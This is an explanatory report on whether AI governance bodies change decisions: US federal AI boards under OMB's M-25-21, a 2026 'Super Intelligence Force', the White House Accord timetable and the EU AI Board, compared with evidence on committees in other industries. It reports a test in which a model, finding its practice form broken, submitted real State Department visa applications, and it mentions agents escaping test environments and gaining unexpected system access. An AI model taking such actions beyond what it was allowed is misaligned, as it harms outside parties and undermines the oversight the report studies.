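In December 2026 President Trump's Super Intelligence Force agreed with six companies on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, which is the clearest sign so far that a government body can change what AI companies do. The older American bodies coordinate federal agencies' own use of AI, and the rules leave most of the important decisions to individual officials. But agencies have to publish some of those decisions, which companies rarely do, so outsiders are more likely to find out whether a review changed a decision.

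### AI governance boards in federal agencies

Federal agencies might use AI to help diagnose patients, assess visa applicants or detect benefit fraud. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for such uses. In 2024, its memorandum M-24-10 required large agencies to convene AI governance boards. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced that memorandum but kept the boards.

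The requirement applies to 24 major agencies. A deputy secretary or someone of similar rank chairs each board, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. Members must include people responsible for areas such as cybersecurity, budgets, law, privacy and civil rights. Agencies had 90 days to convene a board but could use an existing committee, so an agency might have complied just by adding AI to that committee's agenda.

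OMB's strictest rules are for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. The agency must test the system before deployment and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews this assessment, and an official then signs to accept the remaining risk. None of these steps requires the board's approval.

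| Decision | Who makes it | What the agency must record or publish |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact really is | An agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule | A written explanation and a public summary |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | A signature, with the reviewer's comments on file |
| Whether to waive a requirement | The chief AI officer | A report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary |
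| Whether a small pilot may skip the requirements | The chief AI officer | A central record |

The memorandum gives the board no veto or budget and does not require anyone to reply to its advice. The board may still have influence through its chair, since a deputy secretary can give orders to most of the officials in the table. An agency can also give its board more power than OMB requires.

The independent reviewer is in a slightly better position, because the person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but doesn't have to answer them. OpenAI's promise to justify such decisions in writing goes further.

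A board that changes decisions might not make them more cautious. OMB wrote M-25-21 largely to speed up the government's adoption of AI, and told agencies to reduce "bureaucratic bottlenecks". A board that persuaded its agency to deploy a system sooner would be doing what OMB asked.

### What waivers and inventories can show

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI uses followed the rules, and they must stop any use that does not comply. Most must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

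A short list of waivers is not very reassuring by itself. Suppose an agency has 40 AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Officials decide that 30 of them don't meet the definition, and the agency makes the other 10 follow the rules. It can truthfully report that it granted no waivers, although three-quarters of the uses are exempt from the requirements. Outsiders would learn this only if they also read the agency's summaries of the 30 exemptions.

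If the chief AI officer reversed six of those exemptions, that would be good evidence of six changed decisions, because officials had put their original view in writing and the agency then did something else. But the credit would belong to the chief AI officer unless the board's minutes showed that the board had raised the problem first.

A system that disappears from an inventory is harder to interpret. The agency may have stopped using it after a review, or because it worked badly, cost too much or its contract ended. Even if the agency stopped because the system broke OMB's rules, it might have done so without a board, just as OpenAI might have restricted Astra under its framework without the SAG.

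### The Chief AI Officer Council

OMB also chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, where the chief AI officers of the major agencies meet representatives of the White House's science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council coordinates how agencies use AI and develops shared templates, technical resources and examples. OMB did not give the council its own budget or the power to overrule agencies or require them to reply. But agencies can't easily ignore it, because OMB also oversees their budgets. The council will close in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

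The Norwegian and German studies suggest that sharing information should be the easiest task for such a council. American evidence on this comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2026 GAO reported on how the defence and homeland security departments, among others, buy AI. k4i's blog post *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast* says the report found that agencies learned hard lessons separately and failed to share them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* mentions a lack of skilled staff and complicated costs.

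If the blog's summary is right, the council had not solved this problem by the time of GAO's review. Agencies may still have shared templates or advice on other subjects through the council, and some of the purchases may have come before it could help.

GAO also checked whether OMB's guidance addressed ten problems that experts had identified in protecting privacy when agencies use AI. As of January 2026, the guidance gave direction on two and did not fully address the other eight, according to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*. GAO suggested that OMB could use the council as a forum where agencies share what works, perhaps because it thought OMB was not making enough use of the council.

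Even if privacy protection improved, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to the council. In 2025 GAO counted ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in the government's use of AI, and 94 AI requirements with government-wide scope or consequences. Several of the groups could plausibly claim credit for the same improvement.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI companies signed the White House Accord. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. He assigned the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay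 Clayton* (2026).

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force already have powerful government jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, who leads the Pentagon's technology work, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the vice-president and the defence secretary are also members. The White House had released few details, so it is unclear whether the Force has its own budget or staff.

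The Force has no known power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Ferguson could therefore act on something he learned from the Force, but he would be using the FTC's powers.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force mostly decided how it would work. It adopted a charter and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

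The Force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027 if the count starts at its first meeting. One question before it is whether the law should require AI developers to report security breaches to the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. It is too early to tell, but a recommendation that became law would be much better evidence of real protections than the Force's charter.

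### Did the Force change how companies handle incidents?

The Force's first case involved Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in tests between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

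After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the Force said that developers must report incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

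It is unclear how much this changed. Anthropic had itself reported the visa applications to the government, and may already have been working on the problem. The State Department also said that its systems were never compromised, so they may have needed little patching, although Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions at the same time. Crediting the Force would require knowing what Anthropic planned to do before it heard from Clayton.

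The Force put Michael in charge of designing a system through which developers can warn the government about breaches and other problems. The system could eventually speed up disclosure, which has sometimes taken companies months. A good test would be whether the average delay falls after the system starts, though companies might also report faster because of bad publicity.

The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. The meeting probably did not prompt this document, because three agencies are unlikely to have written it overnight. They had probably started before the Force first met.

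The Justice Department's response is easier to connect to the Force. On 13 October it created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, partly to serve as its main point of contact with the White House's group. The task force has asked the department's lawyers to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This gives it a chance to influence a case before the main decisions are made. But the new task force took over the work of an AI task force that the department had announced in January, so the department might have reorganised anyway.

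### The timetable for the White House Accord

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House's account of what they agreed appears in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
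| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment, including whether they gain access to systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

This is fairly good evidence that a coordinating body influenced companies' plans. The meeting added dates to what the accord already called for. The White House is the source, but it named the companies, and they could contradict it publicly. Some companies may have intended to meet these dates anyway, and the accord is still voluntary.

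The effect will probably differ between companies. OpenAI already has the SSC and four outside assessors, so it may not have to change much. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind seemed to have a board committee on risk in 2025, so a first committee meeting at either would be a visible change.

If the Force persuaded every company to create a board committee, that would change how the companies are organised but not necessarily what they train or release. The Force's 120 days run out about two weeks after the January deadline, so unless the White House extends them, somebody else will have to check whether the committees do any work after their first meeting.

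### The EU's AI Board

The EU's AI Board has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act created it. It has one representative from each member state and advises the European Commission and national governments. It can issue opinions and recommendations, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so the board cannot block a model on its own.

A meeting of the board would show only that governments had complied with the Act. If national regulators then began to interpret the rules in the same way, that would suggest the board had helped them share information. To show that the board changed a decision, a researcher would compare a Commission draft from before the board's advice with the final version, and check whether the board had asked for the changes. Members might ask mainly for changes that protect their own countries' interests, which would be negative coordination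 between governments rather than between ministries.

### Are governments easier to check than companies?

An outsider can learn more about a federal agency's decisions on AI than about OpenAI's, but not much more about the advice behind them.

| What an outsider might want to know | Federal agencies under M-25-21 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | OMB publishes the rules | The company publishes its framework |
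| Which systems are in use? | Most agencies publish a yearly inventory | The company publishes test results when it deploys major models |
| When did someone make an exception? | Agencies publish a summary of each waiver | The company promises to announce if it relaxes its requirements because of a rival |
| What did reviewers advise? | Their comments go into the agency's impact assessment, which it need not publish | The SAG's advice stays inside the company |
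| Who can check? | GAO, on behalf of Congress | Four assessors, none of them assigned to study the committees |

GAO can also check what an agency reports about itself. It has reviewed AI at 23 of the 24 major agencies, including whether their reporting was comprehensive and accurate. For a separate review of generative AI, it used inventories from 11 agencies and interviewed officials from OMB and the White House's science office. No outside body routinely checks what the SAG or the SSC reports about itself.

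The government is much less open about defence and intelligence. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its safety requirements for high-impact uses, and neither they nor the Defense Department has to publish an inventory of AI uses. Some of these exemptions are reasonable, because an enemy could learn from a list of military AI systems. But they mean outsiders know least about some of the uses that could do the most harm, as with models that companies use only internally.

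Publishing decisions also doesn't reveal what persuaded the people who made them, but interviews might. Researchers studying an agency's AI board could start from a published waiver and ask the chief AI officer, the reviewer and the deputy secretary what each had wanted before the board met.

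## Do similar committees in other industries change measurable outcomes?

In other industries, results have often improved after organisations created committees or made someone clearly responsible for a goal. The improvements were mostly modest, and the evidence on environmental committees conflicts. Researchers in these fields can compare dozens or even thousands of organisations, but they see only the committees and the results, not the decisions in between. This differs from OpenAI, where we can see some of the decisions but not what the committees contributed to them.

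### Careful companies and their committees

In a joint safety committee, workers and managers meet to find hazards and prevent injuries. Comparing injury rates at factories with and without a committee can be a very misleading test of whether committees work, because careful factories may be more likely to create one and may have fewer injuries even without it.

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
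|---|---|---|
| Careful factories (2 injuries a year per 100 workers) | 40 | 10 |
| Careless factories (6 injuries a year per 100 workers) | 10 | 40 |
| Average injuries per 100 workers | 2.8 | 5.2 |

In this example, the factories with committees have 46% fewer injuries even though the committees do nothing. This is the selection problem, which arises because the organisations that choose to have a committee were already different.

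Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing each factory with itself before and after it created a committee. In the example, they would correctly find no effect. But they could still be misled if a new director created the committee and replaced the most dangerous machines in the same year. A factory might also create a committee after an unusually bad year, in which case its injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

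An effective committee can seem harmful if it encourages workers to report injuries. Suppose injuries at a factory fall from ten a year to eight, but workers now report three-quarters of them instead of half. The official count rises from five to six.

### Diversity committees

The most detailed evidence comes from Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They examined which of seven programmes led to more women and black people in management at 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. One programme was a diversity committee, whose members came from different departments, suggested changes and monitored progress.

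Personnel managers told the researchers when each programme started and ended. The figures on who held management jobs came from annual reports that employers had to file with the federal government, so the researchers did not have to rely on a company's opinion of its own committee. They compared each workplace with itself over time, adjusting for its other programmes, its size, lawsuits, the local labour market and changes that affected all workplaces in a given year.

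| Managers who were | Average share when the committee was created | Estimated share with the committee | Change in odds (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 23.0% | 26.2% | +19% (13% to 26%) |
| Black women | 1.4% | 1.8% | +27% (22% to 34%) |
| Black men | 2.0% | 2.2% | +12% (7% to 18%) |
| White men | 63.0% | 61.1% | −8% (−13% to −3%) |

The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the article. The percentage changes look large for black women because so few were managers to begin with. In a workplace with 100 managers, a committee would mean about three more white women, but less than one more black woman or man.

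The committees did better than some more popular programmes. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training to managers, while 19% had a committee. But training was not followed by a clear increase for any of the three groups, and the share of black women fell slightly.

Kalev and colleagues worried that an event such as a threatened lawsuit might lead an employer both to create a committee and to promote more women. If so, the share of women might have started to change shortly before the committee began. To check for this, they added markers for the two or three years before each programme started, and the results hardly changed. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point, in case these had been changing faster than the rest, and found similar effects.

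These checks make it unlikely that the committees were only a sign of progressive employers. But they can't rule out the possibility that a new manager arrived in the same year as the committee and would have promoted more women without it. The researchers also could not distinguish senior managers from those just above a first-line supervisor, so a committee might have increased the number of women in management without giving them much power.

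### Risk management at banks

Banks are in some ways a closer comparison, because their risk managers also aim to prevent rare, large losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 to find out whether risk managers restrained traders and executives or had been appointed just to satisfy regulators.

Each bank's yearly score depended on six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average bank's.

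The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large improvement, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. For a typical bank, that means 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Given the standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

This estimate compares each bank with itself over time, so a bank that was always cautious would not distort it. That matters because banks' attitudes to risk seem to persist. Banks that did badly during Russia's financial crisis in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade than similar banks, and did not strengthen it any faster.

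A bank that becomes more cautious might still both reduce its risks and promote its risk officer. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a change in risk management that did not come from the bank's own attitudes. Many banks had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a major change in banking law. They used the improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk.

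This test assumes that what similar banks did was not connected with a bank's later risk in any other way. If regulators had pressed all large banks both to hire risk officers and to take fewer risks, the test would overstate the risk officers' effect. The researchers say the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They also drew their sample from the largest banks at the end of 2007, which leaves out any bank that had already failed.

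The study is stronger evidence about risk management as a whole than about committees. Taken separately, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee was significantly related to changes in a bank's tail risk over the full period. During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks whose board committees had been more experienced and active had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. But that result comes from comparing different banks, so it is more exposed to the selection problem.

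Having a risk officer was a poor sign that a bank was safe. The share of the banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 97% by 2007, but the financial crisis still happened. In 2007, only 28% of the banks had a risk officer among their five highest-paid people.

### Environmental committees

Some companies have a board committee for corporate social responsibility, which usually includes the environment and the treatment of workers. *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* (Chu, Li and Zou, 2025) covers more than 18,000 listed companies in 71 countries between 2002 and 2018. Companies that voluntarily created such a committee later had lower carbon emissions and fewer employee injuries. They also introduced more policies, training and reporting, which may be how the committees made a difference.

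To reduce the selection problem, the researchers matched each company that created a committee with one in the same country and industry that never had a committee and was similar in the year before the committee began. The main results held. But matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure, so it would miss a chief executive's recent worry about climate change.

Earlier evidence was much less favourable. Among companies in environmentally sensitive industries between 2003 and 2008, environmental oversight by the board was mostly unrelated to whether they complied with regulations, prevented pollution or invested in environmental equipment. This oversight was close to ceremonial. Directors said in interviews that it protected their companies' reputations and kept them out of trouble with regulators, but was not necessarily meant to improve environmental performance.

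Both sets of results could be right, since they cover different companies, years and outcomes. Companies that already faced strict pollution rules may have had less room to improve, but this explanation is not very convincing because Chu and colleagues found larger environmental improvements in industries where environmental issues mattered more to the business. Committees may also have a small average effect that is easier to detect in a sample of 18,000 companies.

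India and South Africa required some companies to have a committee, and in those countries the researchers found no significant relation between committees and results. They think this supports their view that voluntary committees work, since a company that chooses to create one has weighed the advantages and disadvantages. But the same pattern would appear if committees did nothing and only responsible companies volunteered, because a law that made irresponsible companies create committees too would remove the apparent benefit. With only two countries, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

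*Steering Sustainability* (Caccialanza, 2026) examined 2,202 listed companies in 11 countries and found that larger, more diverse and more independent boards improved companies' environmental, social and governance performance. But ratings of such performance may reward a company for its policies and procedures as well as its results, so a new committee could raise the rating without reducing pollution or injuries.

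The injury result also concerns committees of directors, who may rarely visit a factory floor. Joint committees of workers and managers have different information and powers, so they could be either more effective or less effective.

### What seems to make a difference

The clearest pattern is that someone needs to be responsible for the result. At the American workplaces, full-time diversity staff had broadly similar effects to committees. Training, performance evaluations, mentoring and networking tended to work better for at least one group when an employer had a committee, a specialist or a formal plan with goals. Kalev and colleagues argue that managers with many other targets tend to neglect a shared goal that nobody in particular is responsible for.

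This does not mean that a single officer is better than a committee. The committees in the study made people from several departments share responsibility, and they worked without extra staff. Both the committees and the specialists had a specific job, which included checking regularly whether anything had improved.

Outside inspection seems to help too. Federal contractors had to follow equal employment rules, but signing a contract did not in itself lead to more women or black people in management. After the government reviewed a workplace's compliance, however, the odds that a manager was a white woman or a black man rose by about 8%, with no clear change for black women. The reviewed workplaces may have been about to improve for other reasons.

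Outside pressure can also change outcomes without a committee. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. Air quality improved within a mile of the factories, so it is unlikely that the companies only changed their reporting. They made the reductions by spending on new equipment. A committee that recommends such spending may need support from investors or regulators.

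The people on a board matter as well as its structure. Chen, De Silva and Slechten followed directors of American companies from 2000 to 2017 and found that directors' environmental records at earlier companies affected toxic releases at their current one. They accounted for the possibility that companies with good records prefer directors with good records. The study concerns whole boards, but it suggests outsiders should look at what a committee's members did in previous jobs.

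None of these studies isolates the effect of direct access to the board. The bank study comes closest, because it measures the risk officer's rank and pay and the quality of the board's committee. But a highly paid risk officer might be powerful without meeting the directors alone.

### Would the same be true of AI developers?

Some of these findings probably apply to AI developers. The diversity study's explanation does not depend on the industry, and it fits the interviews at technology companies, where product managers earned promotions by launching products.

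The banks had an incentive problem similar to that of AI developers. A trader can earn bonuses for years from a risk that looks profitable until it causes a huge loss. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the trader is skilful or just lucky so far. An AI executive who releases a dangerous model will also look successful if no accident follows. Both industries therefore need an insider who can recognise the danger and has enough authority to object.

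But there are far too few AI developers to repeat these studies with them. Kalev and colleagues had 16,265 yearly observations, while five years of data on the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded would provide 60.

One could learn little from 60 observations. Suppose six of the companies have an effective committee and six have none. Each year, a company without a committee has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and a committee halves that to 5%. Over five years, we would expect three accidents in the group without committees and one or two in the other. But there is about a 31% chance that the companies with committees would have at least as many accidents as the rest, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the committees had no effect.

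The real comparison would be harder, because the companies do not divide neatly into two groups. Only one of those 12 had a dedicated management committee for AI risk in 2025. If the companies that signed the White House Accord all create board committees in early 2027, few large American developers will soon be without one. Researchers would then have to compare companies before and after the change. The companies would also have acted under political pressure, which would make them a little more like those in India and South Africa.

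Researchers studying banks could use share prices, which fall on bad days every year, instead of waiting for a bank to collapse. The nearest equivalent in AI might be smaller incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. These are more common than disasters, but a good committee might lead a company to find and disclose more of them, as in the factory where workers reported more injuries. Smaller incidents may also have different causes from the worst ones, so a company could prevent most escapes from its test environments and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

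AI also changes too quickly for a simple comparison over time. The diversity study had a median of 25 years of data for each workplace. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became independent only in September 2024, and less than two years later the company was rewriting its safety framework. By then its models had also become much more capable. If new capabilities doubled the risk of an accident and a committee cut that doubled risk by 30%, the risk would still be 40% higher than before, and the committee would wrongly appear to have failed.

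There is also no agreed way to measure whether an AI safety committee succeeds. Researchers can count an employer's managers or look up a bank's share price. But much of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from the companies that had them, and published scores for safety frameworks mostly measure what companies promise.

Even the most favourable results might not be good enough for AI. A diversity committee can succeed by slightly influencing many promotions, even if it misses a few, but a safety committee could improve nine releases and still fail disastrously on the tenth. A 13% reduction in tail risk was valuable for the banks, but the same proportional reduction would only lower a 15% chance of catastrophe to about 13%.

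Bank shareholders lose money when a bank takes a bad risk, so a risk officer who prevents one helps the bank's owners. Much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on people with no connection to the developer. The environmental studies are more relevant to AI because pollution also harms outsiders, but their results are the least consistent.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply a number from any of these studies to OpenAI or Anthropic. The studies are more useful for deciding what to ask about a committee: whether anyone is specifically responsible for reducing the risk, how senior that person is, whether members understand the subject, and whether an outside inspector checks the results. If a company doesn't have good answers, the evidence from other industries gives little support to the claim that its committee works.
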